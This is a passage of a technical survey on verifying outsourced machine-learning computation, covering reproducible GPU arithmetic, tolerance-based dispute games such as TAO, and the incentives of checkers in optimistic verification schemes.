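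Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million) on three types of Nvidia GPU. In every pairing, the provider and auditor got identical weights. The prototype added 20–40% to the provider's training time and 30–70% to the auditor's. After compression, the log was 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2.

Almost all of the log is unnecessary. For GPT-2, it had about 92 million entries per step, and the auditor needed about 21 of them to correct its rounding. But the provider cannot tell in advance which entries an auditor using another GPU will need. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens (pieces of text), so the log took up about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would take up about 16 petabytes, and a larger model would normally log more per token.

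Arun and colleagues object to the size of the log, and they understate their case by saying that the GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters when it had 117 million. They also note that nothing guarantees rounding differences will stay within the extra digits. The measurements give this second objection some support. For convolutions, a common operation in image classifiers, the provider had to log values as far from a boundary as a fifth of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers. If a difference exceeded the logged range, an honest provider could fail the audit.

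Their third objection is less convincing. They say the method needs a higher precision than the client wants, while developers are moving to lower ones. But a client who wants 16-bit results could have the provider compute in FP32, although Srivastava and colleagues tested only FP64 computation for FP32 results. The method also works with PyTorch's existing kernels, so nobody has to rewrite them for each new operator. In the tests, slightly coarser rounding removed the need for any corrections without hurting accuracy. If that held for other models, the log could be much smaller.

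The log also gives a dishonest provider some influence over the result, because the provider can choose the rounding direction wherever the auditor's value lies near a boundary. With *n* such values, it could in principle choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because all of those models come from the correct data and settings. Their argument requires the auditor to check that its own value is near a boundary before it copies the logged direction. They leave open what a provider could achieve by controlling only the directions near boundaries.

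### One fixed hardware and software stack: EigenAI

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, avoid the differences between GPUs by allowing only one type. Each request to their service specifies the GPU type, driver version, exact software package and random seed. They also replaced the kernels whose results could vary between runs. In the new kernels, threads add their subtotals in a fixed pattern of pairs instead of each adding to a shared total when it finishes.

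One test ran the system on two separate H100 machines with 1,000 prompts. Across 10,000 runs, the hashes of the prompts, the output text and the model's internal scores for each token all matched. Changing the number of GPUs in a machine made no difference. But between an A100 and an H100, none of the outputs matched, although the scores differed by only about one part in ten million.

The custom kernels reach 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard ones, so standardizing the hardware adds by far the least overhead per operation of any remedy. It does not prevent mismatches caused by defective hardware. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, and they now require operators to turn on error correction. Without it, an honest provider could lose its bond because of a defective memory chip.

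EigenAI settles a challenge without bisection. A committee, chosen in proportion to its members' deposits, reruns the whole request inside trusted execution environments and votes on whether the output is identical to the provider's. The provider's answer stands if at least two thirds agree. One honest party can therefore detect a false answer but can't overturn it alone. Alves and colleagues assume that two thirds of the deposits belong to honest members.

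Bisection would also work on such a stack, but the referee would need the same type of GPU or a program that reproduces its rounding exactly, and a blockchain contract has neither. The requirement could also be hard to meet years later, after the parties have replaced their hardware.

### What each remedy demands

| | Number formats | Hardware | Extra time | Several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps in Verde | FP32 | different GPUs that follow the same FP32 standard | 58–374% | no |
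| RepOps in Open-1B | 8-bit integers and bf16 | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 420–580% with integers | 48, for training |
| Logged rounding | FP32, computed in FP64 | three types of Nvidia GPU | 20–40% for the provider, 30–70% for the auditor | no |
| EigenAI | several, including 4-bit weights | one type of GPU | 2–5% per kernel | yes, for inference |

The times have different baselines, so they allow only a rough comparison. A company that can tell its suppliers which GPU to use has little reason to accept the overhead of RepOps. But requiring one type of GPU would exclude most participants in a market open to strangers with mixed hardware, and most people who want to check a published model at home.

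### Batch-invariant kernels

Even on a single type of GPU, a busy server may give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company attributes the differences to the changing number of other requests in the batch.

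A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to achieve this is to use one kernel configuration for all sizes, which reduced speed by about 20% for Thinking Machines. For attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, they split each sum into parts of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of parts. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these changes, all 1,000 of the model's answers matched. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the batch-invariant kernels.

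Batch-invariant kernels help in disputes because a challenger, who does not know which other requests shared the provider's batch, can run the disputed request alone. The challenger still needs the same type of GPU and the same software version as the provider, since these kernels do not remove differences caused by changing either.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted the approach. The approach can slow a server under real traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size so the server can keep its faster kernels.

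More recent work has removed most of the slowdown. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that mismatches come from switching between them. They therefore fix the few values that determine the choice of kernel. On servers with several GPUs, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the serving programs' own repeatable modes.

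Training software has moved in the same direction. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic and batch-invariant throughout. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a library for large training runs, adds only about 2% to the running time. But the mode reproduces a run only if the work is divided among the GPUs in the same way, so a challenger would need a cluster like the provider's.

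### Exact sums instead of a fixed order

Rhyner and colleagues point out that fixing the order of addition is not enough for low-precision arithmetic, because AMD and Nvidia hardware round intermediate results differently. Their system, CertiSum, makes the sums exact, so the order no longer matters.

It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale that is a power of two. Every product in a sum is then a whole multiple of a common unit. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, without rounding. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no subtotal can exceed that limit, whatever order the products are added in, and the GPU's ordinary result is exact. For example, products of 3, −5 and 12 units have absolute values that add up to 20, far below the limit.

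Adding up all the sizes for every entry would be slow, so CertiSum records summary figures for each row, such as the largest value and the total size, and uses them to calculate an upper limit for many entries at once. If it can't show that an entry is exact, it recomputes the entry by a slower exact method. On a set of educational web pages, 99.2% of the matrix entries stayed within the FP32 limit.

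With CertiSum, AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 produced identical weights and optimizer states in a 200-step training test of an 8-billion-parameter model. Without it, their losses differed from the start, typically by about 0.75% on the web pages. On AMD hardware, the model also stayed identical when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and the division of work during the run. The larger training jobs ran 11.8–60.5% slower with CertiSum than with ordinary MXFP4, but still at least as fast as with ordinary bf16.

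Exact sums would also make a referee's job easier. The correct value of a disputed entry would depend only on its inputs, so a referee could check it with whole-number arithmetic on any computer, without a GPU or knowing the order in which the provider added. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) removes floating-point numbers from inference altogether, while Agatha removed them from much of its arithmetic.

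CertiSum needs recent GPUs that support MXFP4 directly, and the tests used at most four at a time. It makes only the matrix multiplications, attention and gradient sums exact. The parties still have to agree on the random choices, the order of the data and identical versions of every other operator.

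## Accepting results within a rounding tolerance

The remedies so far make honest runs identical, but they slow computation or restrict the hardware and number formats. Alternatively, each party can use its own GPU and normal kernels, and two results count as the same if rounding could explain the difference. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking model outputs, some tolerance will probably remain necessary because providers use different GPUs and software. TAO, designed by Yao and colleagues, uses this idea in a dispute game. Its main difficulty is that bisection relies on a property of exact equality that approximate equality lacks.

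### Why a tolerance upsets the search

Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) point out in *Fault-tolerant software voters based on fuzzy equivalence relations* that comparison within a fixed tolerance, unlike exact equality, may not be transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, 1.00 matches 1.08 and 1.08 matches 1.16, but 1.00 does not match 1.16.

Suppose two honest parties run the earlier program, which doubles 3, adds one and doubles again. One gets 6, 7 and 14, while the other's machine rounds badly and gets 6.06, 7.06 and 14.12. With a tolerance of 0.1, they agree after the first two steps and disagree after the third. The dispute search therefore ends at the last doubling, although both parties doubled correctly.

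The referee can avoid convicting an honest party by making both sides start the disputed step from the same number. If the challenger accepts the provider's 7.06, doubling it gives 14.12 and the referee clears the provider. But the referee also clears a dishonest provider who changed 6 to 6.06 on purpose, because each step is within the tolerance even though the final answer is not. A cheat can therefore make a small change at every step, and the scheme's security depends on how far those changes can add up.

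*Homogeneous redundancy*, a documentation page for the volunteer computing platform BOINC, says that comparing results within a tolerance fails for programs in which small numerical differences grow unpredictably. BOINC's remedy is to send every copy of such a job to the same kind of machine.

### How TAO narrows a dispute

Before any job, the model's owner publishes Merkle roots for the weights and the operator graph, together with an error threshold for each operator. Neither side can change the thresholds during a dispute. The provider's commitment to a result also includes its GPU type, kernel versions and number formats. A challenger that reruns the model and finds that the output differs by more than the thresholds allow can open a dispute.

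1. The provider divides the disputed part of the graph into *N* consecutive slices. For each slice, it posts hashes of the tensors that enter and leave, with Merkle proofs that the operators and weights belong to the published model.
2. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first one whose output exceeds a threshold.
3. By naming that slice, the challenger accepts all the earlier ones and the tensors that enter the disputed one. The parties then divide it again.
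4. They stop when one operator is left, with inputs that both sides have accepted.

An operator's output may contain millions of numbers, so TAO compares the distribution of errors. The challenger sorts the errors by size and reads off percentiles: the error that 50% of the entries stay below, the error that 99% stay below, and so on up to the largest. If *e*(*p*) is the error at percentile *p* and τ(*p*) the threshold there, the output fails when

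max over *p* of *e*(*p*)/τ(*p*) > 1

Suppose the thresholds are 0.000002 at the 50th percentile and 0.00003 for the largest error. A provider that shifts every entry by 0.00001 stays below the second threshold but exceeds the first. The challenger applies the same test to relative errors, which are errors divided by the size of the entry.

Yao and colleagues tested models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators. With two slices per round, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds. For BERT-large, a text model, using 12 or more slices per round reduced this from about 11 rounds to about three. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices, because the time saved levels off after that and the proofs get larger.

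### Two checks on the last operator

The challenger chooses how to settle the last step. It first recomputes the operator and checks whether each entry of the provider's output is within a theoretical limit on rounding error. If any entry is outside the limit, the challenger demands a proof. The provider must then prove that its output differs from an FP32 reference calculation by no more than the limit, and the coordinator verifies the proof. An honest challenger can win this way without anyone else's help.

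If every entry is within the theoretical limit, the challenger can call a committee. Each member reruns the operator, compares the result with the much tighter thresholds, and votes. Committee members need far less computing power than the challenger because they run only one operator, but most of them have to be honest. So when cheating is small enough to pass the theoretical check, one honest party is no longer enough to guarantee that TAO catches it.

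Yao and colleagues reply that common kinds of cheating, such as swapping the model or secretly quantizing it, usually go far beyond the theoretical limit and can be caught without a committee. The committee is for attackers who keep each change small. How often it is needed depends on how tight the theoretical limit is.

### Rounding bounds for a sum

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums. Let *s* be the exact sum of *n* numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and *ŝ* the sum that the computer gets by adding them one after another. Each addition multiplies the running total by 1 + δ, where δ is a rounding error no larger than *u*. For FP32, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The first number passes through *n* − 1 additions, so in the worst case

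|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ γ × (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|), where γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)

This worst case occurs only if every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of *n*. The probabilistic bound therefore replaces γ with approximately λ*u*√(*n* − 1). A larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold, and TAO uses λ = 4.

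For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 4,096, the bounds are:

| | Factor | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4,095*u* / (1 − 4,095*u*) ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 |
| Probabilistic, λ = 4 | 4*u*√4,095 ≈ 1.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.06 |

The probabilistic bound is 16 times tighter. For operators with several stages, TAO adds the error each stage introduces to the error from earlier stages. TAO does not carry the bounds from one operator to the next, because they would soon become too loose to be useful.

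### The assumption behind the tighter bound

Yao and colleagues state that the probabilistic bound holds with at least 99.93% probability. The formula comes from Higham and Mary (2019), *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, but the theorem there gives that probability only for a single chain of roundings. A sum of 4,096 terms has one chain per term, and the theorem adds up their failure probabilities. With λ = 4 this total exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the whole sum.

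A larger λ would fix this while widening the bound moderately. With λ = 8, the theorem gives 99.8% certainty that every entry in a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices stays within the bound, which would still be eight times tighter than the worst case. But a wider bound also gives an attacker more room to alter results without being detected.

In practice λ = 4 looks generous. Higham and Mary tested their bounds on random data and on about a thousand matrices from real applications, and λ = 2.26 was enough everywhere except in two special cases that break the assumption:

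- When all the terms are equal, successive additions make the same rounding error, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling.
- When a program adds a very large number of positive terms, the total becomes so big that each new term rounds away to nothing. The errors then all point the same way. In FP32 this began after about a million terms, and in 16-bit arithmetic after about 10,000.

*A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (Hallman, 2021) notes that later work has weakened the independence assumption, but that the bound is still only a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding. This matters because an honest provider loses if a single entry falls outside the bound. A dishonest user could try to submit an input, such as a blank image, that produces long sums of equal terms, then challenge the provider's result and collect part of its bond.

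GPUs partly avoid this growth in rounding error because they add in parallel. *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for training neural networks, gives the worst-case factor for a balanced tree of additions as *u* log₂ *n*, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. For 4,096 terms that is 12*u*, about 340 times smaller than for one long chain, and it holds without assuming that rounding errors are independent. TAO cannot rely on this factor because it allows providers to add in any order.

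### Thresholds measured on four GPUs

To set the committee's thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of Nvidia GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operator, they compared the outputs from each pair of GPUs and recorded the error percentiles. They then took the largest value at each percentile over all pairs and inputs, and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3.

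The measured errors in BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. In Qwen3-8B, the outputs of most operators differed across GPUs by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth, while the theoretical limits were mostly between a thousandth and a hundredth.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether 50 inputs were enough. For 90% of the operators, the running median of the errors changed by at most 5% over the last ten inputs, which shows that the typical error had settled. However, the thresholds depend on the largest error seen, and a rare input can produce a larger one without affecting the median, so the safety factor has to cover such inputs.

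The direct test for false alarms used 1,000 honest runs of each model, and none led to a dispute. If the true rate were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no disputes would be less than 5%, so the test rules out rates that high fairly well. But it can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would produce no disputes 37% of the time. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so at 0.1% per run, and with independent errors, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

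### Attacks within the tolerance

Yao and colleagues attacked their own system by acting as a dishonest provider that knows the model, the input and all the tolerance limits. The attacker adds a small change to each operator's output and uses gradients to find the changes that most favour a chosen wrong answer. After every update, it trims the changes to keep them within the limits.

They attacked BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and ResNet-152, an image classifier. For each input, they sorted the possible wrong answers by how far they trailed the right one, divided them into fifths, and picked one at random from each fifth as a target. The theoretical limits faced 2,500 attacks per model and the measured thresholds 1,250. Averaged over the five groups, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

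| Model | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0% |

The worst-case bound never rejects an honest provider's result if the hardware follows the standard rounding rules, but it is too loose to stop these attacks. The probabilistic bound stops most of them but depends on the independence assumption. The measured thresholds stopped all of them, even when Yao and colleagues multiplied the limits by 3. They use the same symbol for this multiplier and for the safety factor, so the loosest setting may be the normal threshold.

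The 0% for Qwen3-8B is less reassuring than it looks because the tests used unlikely tokens as targets. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a token that leads another by *g* points is *e*^*g* times as likely. Even in the easiest group, the targets trailed the right token by about 18 points on average, a gap that makes a token tens of millions of times less likely. A real attacker could wait for a step where another token scores almost as high as the right one.

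The failed attacks show how much such an attacker might achieve. In the easiest group, they narrowed the gap by an average of 0.77 points under the measured thresholds and 2.05 points under thresholds three times as loose. If an attack can narrow the gap to the runner-up by the same amount, a provider could reverse the model's choice whenever the leading token is less than about twice as likely as the runner-up, or about eight times as likely under the looser thresholds. Gaps this small are common in ordinary text.

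Yao and colleagues conclude that permitted changes do not naturally compound. Their data support this for honest runs, where the differences between GPUs stayed roughly level from the first operator to the last. However, the attacks show that deliberate changes do compound. A shift of 0.77 points is tens of thousands of times larger than the typical rounding difference in one operator. A challenger would notice this shift in the final scores, but the dispute would end at an operator whose output is within its threshold. Attacks on the runner-up token by outside researchers would be a better test.

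### Near-ties between tokens

Even without an attacker, rounding can change which of two tokens a model picks when their scores are almost the same, as in the differing answers about Richard Feynman's birthplace. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports a similar effect in a program that calculates poker strategies. Near a point where two actions were equally good, 4 of 20 identical runs ended at a result about 0.6% away from the others.

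Yao and colleagues propose a tie-break rule that all parties accept in advance. When tokens have nearly equal scores, the rule could pick the one that comes first in a fixed order or use a hash of public data to choose among them.

A tie-break rule for tokens with nearly equal scores has to define "nearly equal", which creates a new boundary. Suppose the rule covers gaps below 0.001. One honest machine may compute a gap of 0.00099 and apply the tie-break, while another computes 0.00101 and takes the leading token. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that when independently written programs for the same task make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision, nothing can guarantee that their decisions agree.

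In the dispute game, the parties can avoid this problem by checking the provider's scores within the tolerance, then applying the rule to those scores alone. The choice of token is then an exact calculation from agreed inputs, and the challenger continues from the provider's token. But the provider has some influence over close calls because it can move the scores within the tolerance. Choosing by hash makes that influence harder to use but does not remove it, because the provider can still push a gap across the boundary.

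### Cost and deterrence

TAO uses Nvidia's normal kernels with settings that make repeated runs on the same machine more consistent. These settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3% on 100 text samples. But all the tests used FP32, and a provider that normally uses 16-bit arithmetic would lose much more speed by switching to FP32.

A challenger needs between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass to find the disputed operator, not counting its first run of the model or the provider's work. The range is wide because some operators take much more computation than others, so slices with equal numbers of operators can take very different amounts.

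On an Ethereum test network, posting a result took about 226,000 gas, roughly 11 times the 21,000 an ordinary payment takes. A whole dispute took about 2 million gas, or about 100 times as much as a payment. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, co-written by two of TAO's designers, leaves open which optimistic method adds the least overhead to normal GPU execution.

With a tolerance, the referee can miss a fraud or convict an honest provider, so the penalty for cheating has to allow for both errors. Let *C* be the cost of honest work, *C*′ the cost of a cheap substitute, *q* the chance that someone checks, ε₁ the rate of missed frauds and ε₂ the rate of false alarms. The penalty *S* deters a provider from using the substitute if

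*S* > (*C* − *C*′) / (*d* − ε₂), where *d* = *q*(1 − ε₁)

Suppose honest work costs $10, the substitute costs $2, and someone checks 5% of the results. If checks miss one fraud in a thousand, *d* is 4.995%. With no false alarms, the penalty must exceed about $160. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the highest rate consistent with the honest runs, it must exceed about $170. At 4% it must exceed about $800, and above 4.995% no penalty would work. The formula is cautious because it applies the false-alarm rate to every job, although only checked jobs can raise a false alarm.

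The condition covers only cheap substitutes. For targeted changes to the output, Yao and colleagues assume that a successful attack costs far more than the payment for the job. They base this on their attack tests, which provide little evidence about cases where two possible outputs are nearly tied. The assumption also doesn't account for what an attacker could gain outside the system, such as by betting on the model's answer.

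The payment rule for random audits also has a weakness. Committee members receive a share of the penalty if they convict and a fixed fee if they acquit. Unless the two amounts are equal, members have a financial reason to prefer one verdict.

### Lower precision, new hardware and training

The FP32 results may not apply to the formats that developers normally use. TAO assumes that hardware follows the standard rounding rules, and Arun and colleagues note that Nvidia GPUs generally do so in FP32 but less widely in 16-bit FP16. The worst-case formula also stops working when (*n* − 1)*u* reaches 1, which happens at 2,049 terms for sums kept entirely in FP16, although GPUs often keep the subtotals in a more precise format. The thresholds would also have to be much looser when the final result has only 16 bits, because two honestly computed outputs on either side of a rounding boundary can differ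 by almost 1% in bf16.

Work on testing GPU kernels gives mixed evidence about calibration at low precision. *MKEvolve* (2026) found that every fixed threshold it tried for the final output of a bf16 attention calculation either rejected correct results or missed bugs, and that calibrating a threshold for each operator was more reliable. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), calibrated limits were typically about 200 times tighter than hand-picked ones and caught more bugs, with 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct runs. But *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 23–54% for several sets of tolerances tuned on a small separate set of inputs. Calibrating each operator is therefore sensible, but TAO's clean record in FP32 is weak evidence that it would do as well on 16-bit models.

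New GPUs and software versions can also push honest results outside the old thresholds. Yao and colleagues call this a minor limitation and suggest approving a list of permitted configurations and calibrating each one in advance. If an unexpected but harmless difference appears, the committee would settle the dispute, and the model's owner would update the thresholds. Until that update, the committee has to tell harmless differences from fraud without a threshold made for that hardware. A quantized model or one that uses approximate functions needs its own commitment and calibration.

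Yao and colleagues say TAO could handle training with a two-phase search like Verde's. In an earlier method for checking training, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a verifier repeats parts of a training run and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the provider's. The differences between the two sets of weights grew with the number of repeated steps, even with the same starting weights, data order and set-up. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that a provider could exploit the imprecise tolerance to get an invalid training record accepted. TAO limits how much differences between honest runs can grow by checking one operator from agreed inputs, but a dishonest trainer could use the tolerance in every operator across thousands of steps. The published attacks on TAO cover only single forward passes.

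## Who checks, and why they would bother

TAO's penalty deters a provider only if someone checks its results often enough, and the other dispute games also need a party that is both honest and active. "At least one honest party" contains four separate assumptions:

- Somebody repeats the computation instead of trusting that others will.
- That party has the input, the weights, the right software version and enough hardware.
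- It is not working with the provider or taking its money.
- Its messages reach the referee before the deadline.

Conway and colleagues assume that the data is accessible and that nobody can block a challenger's messages. TrueBit assumes that all participants want to maximise their profit, so it works only if checking is profitable.

### The verifier's dilemma

*Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) describes what it calls the verifier's dilemma, in which cryptocurrency miners can have good reason to accept blocks of transactions without checking them. Only the miner who adds a transaction collects a fee for it, so the others earn nothing by checking it. But a miner who skips the check may build on an invalid block and lose their reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 that temporarily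 disrupted the whole network.

A small game shows how the same problem arises in optimistic verification. A provider saves *D* on a job by using a cheap substitute, and loses its bond *S* if someone proves the fraud. A checker pays *c* to redo the job and earns *r* if it finds a fraud. Compared with an honest provider and an idle checker, the two sides gain or lose these amounts:

| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
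|---|---|---|
| Checker redoes the job | checker *r* − *c*, provider *D* − *S* | checker −*c*, provider 0 |
| Checker does nothing | checker 0, provider *D* | checker 0, provider 0 |

No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the provider never cheats, the checker wastes *c* every time and stops checking. The provider then starts to cheat, which makes checking worthwhile again, which makes cheating a bad idea. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. Let *q* be the share of jobs on which the provider cheats and *p* the share that the checker redoes. The checker is willing to vary its choice only if checking and doing nothing pay the same on average, and the same goes for the provider:

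*qr* − *c* = 0, so *q* = *c*/*r*

*D* − *pS* = 0, so *p* = *D*/*S*

Suppose honest work costs $10, the substitute costs $2, the bond is $800, and a successful challenger gets half of it. Then *D* is $8, *c* is $10 and *r* is $400. The provider cheats on 2.5% of jobs and the checker redoes 1%, so in 10,000 jobs there are 250 frauds and the checker catches two or three.

A larger bond alone does not reduce fraud. With a bond of $8,000 and the same $400 reward, the checker redoes only 0.1% of jobs and the provider still cheats on 2.5%. Raising the reward to $4,000 cuts the fraud rate to 0.25%, but no finite reward brings it to zero as long as checking costs something.

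Conway and colleagues derive the same kind of equilibrium for opML. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, reaches the same dilemma with a more detailed model. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, add a loss *L* that the checker suffers when a fraud succeeds, which lowers the fraud rate to *c*/(*r* + *L*). In their example, a check costs $1, the bond and the reward are each $1 million, the checker would lose $100,000 if a fraud succeeded, and a thief could steal $1 billion. The provider attempts fraud about once in 1.1 million claims, the checker examines 99.9% of claims, and a fraud succeeds about once in 1.1 billion claims.

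The dilemma is therefore mild for a rollup and much worse for an ordinary machine learning job. A rollup holds so much money that the checker has to check almost every time. When the provider can save only $8 by cheating, rare checks are enough to offset that gain, so most of the frauds that do occur succeed.

These rates apply to people who care only about money and know each other's costs. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer, because some participants check out of altruism or to protect their reputation. Teutsch and Reitwießner also expect people with a lot of money depending on a result to check it themselves.

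### Free-riding among several checkers

Adding checkers does not solve the problem. The provider cares only about the chance that at least one of them redoes the job, and in equilibrium this stays at *D*/*S*. In the $800 example, ten checkers would each redo about 0.1% of jobs, so together they would cover the same 1% as a single checker.

More checkers can also increase fraud. Checkers who find the same fraud share the reward, so fraud has to be more common before checking pays. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example with 12 checkers, each examines about 44% of claims, so about five of them examine any given claim. The rate of attempted fraud rises almost fourfold, to about 3.4 per million claims. By their formula, about 3.4 frauds per billion claims succeed, although the paper prints a figure a thousand times higher. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend having as few checkers as possible,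 with some spares in case one goes offline.

Checkers may also share the work unevenly. In *Games in Public Announcement* (2024), an analysis of optimistic blockchains, one possible equilibrium with two checkers is that one checks some of the time and the other never checks.

### Planted errors and jackpots

Checking always pays if frauds are more common than *c*/*r*, so a system can keep checkers busy by planting errors at a higher rate than that. TrueBit plants one in about a thousand jobs on average. If a check costs $10, the prize for finding a planted error then has to be more than $10,000. The errors must also be unpredictable:

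1. The provider commits to a secret random number before it takes a job.
2. It posts the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong.
3. The hash of the next Ethereum block, combined with the secret number, determines whether the provider has to submit the wrong answer. Only the provider can work this out.
4. The provider names one of the two answers as its result, and the checkers decide whether to challenge it.
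5. The provider reveals its secret. If it had to submit the wrong answer, the challengers win the jackpot and the client still gets the right answer.

Each extra challenger cuts every challenger's prize by at least half, so nobody gains by entering several times under false names. But an attacker can use this rule to drive honest checkers away. When the attacker finds a planted error, it challenges a hundred times, which reduces the prize to almost nothing. Once the honest checkers have given up, the attacker posts a false result that nobody examines.

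Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers choose jobs at random and that the system pay for about six checkers per job. If the attacker controls a sixth of the checkers, an average of five others remain for each job, and the chance that none of them picks the job with the false result is less than 1%. Clients pay for this through a tax of 500–5,000% of the job's cost, or $50 to $500 on a $10 job.

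A provider could also publish its secret early to show that the system has not planted an error, so that checkers have little reason to look. To deter this, the system takes the provider's whole deposit and gives half to whoever reports the early publication.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) describes checkers' irregular income as the main drawback of TrueBit's original design. A checker may work through a thousand jobs before winning its first prize, and cannot know how many others will share it.

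### Proofs of independent execution

Instead of planting errors, Koch and Reitwießner assign every job to at least two randomly chosen providers. To stop providers from copying each other's answers, they require a proof of independent execution. Each provider picks a secret string. As it works, it hashes every intermediate state together with a value made from its address and its secret, and builds a Merkle tree over the results. It then posts the root, a hash of its answer, and one leaf with its Merkle proof. The root determines which leaf the provider has to show, so the provider can't know which one until it has built the tree.

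Two honest providers get different trees from the same computation. A lazy provider must therefore either get all of its partner's intermediate states or have the partner build the second tree using the lazy provider's secret. Sharing a secret is risky, because anyone who learns it before the agreed time can report it and take half of the owner's deposit.

Koch and Reitwießner conjecture that a lazy provider has no other way to cheat. They also assume that sending all the states is harder than recomputing them, but this may not hold for training. A 10-gigabit connection could send Open-1B's 16-gigabyte training state in about 13 seconds, while one H100 needs about 15 minutes to compute the next state. Hashing after every operator would give a copier more data to transfer, but it would also slow down honest providers.

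The proof gives no protection when both accounts have the same owner, who can share the secret without fear of betrayal. Random selection makes it less likely that one owner holds every place on a job. An attacker with a sixth of the accounts gets both places on at most 2.8% of jobs with two providers, and all three places on less than 0.5% of jobs with three. But the attacker can see when it holds every place and cheat only then. On those jobs, the client depends on an outside challenger.

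Providers could also form a pool in which one member does the work and the rest copy it. This does no harm as long as that member is honest, but if it makes a mistake or cheats, the others repeat the false answer. Koch and Reitwießner acknowledge that such pools might be more dangerous in their version than in the original, because outsiders have less reason to double-check.

### Attention challenges

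opML's attention challenge tests the checkers. The provider first posts only a hash of its address and its answer. Each checker is supposed to compute the answer and hash it with its own address. If the resulting number falls below a threshold, which happens with probability *t*, the checker has to respond. A checker that fails to respond, or gives a wrong response, pays a penalty *G*. Checkers cannot tell whether they have to respond without knowing the answer, so ignoring the job costs *tG* on average. Doing the work is cheaper if

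*tG* > *c*

Conway and colleagues give the example of a request costing $0.001 to compute, with a penalty of $1 and a response probability of 0.1%. These values only just reach the threshold. Locking up the deposit and posting responses adds $0.002 per request, which they call very low, although it is twice the cost of the computation. The extra cost is proportionally smaller for larger jobs. By the same formula, a $10 job needs a penalty of just over $100 and a response probability of 10%, and the extra cost is about 20 cents per checker.

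Conway and colleagues prove that rational checkers will always do the work, but their proof considers only one alternative, which is ignoring the job. A checker can also guess. A classifier of handwritten digits has only ten possible answers, so a checker can hash each one with the provider's address, see which matches the posted hash, and repeat that answer. For longer outputs, checkers can get the answer from a friend who has computed it, so one computation serves any number of them. Requiring a hash of the intermediate results would prevent guessing but not copying.

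### Random audits

A client can avoid the dilemma by committing to check a fixed share of jobs, whether or not it expects to find anything. In the $800 example, checking slightly more than 1% of jobs makes the expected penalty larger than the $8 saving, so a provider that only wants to save money has no reason to cheat. The checks cost about 10 cents per job on average.

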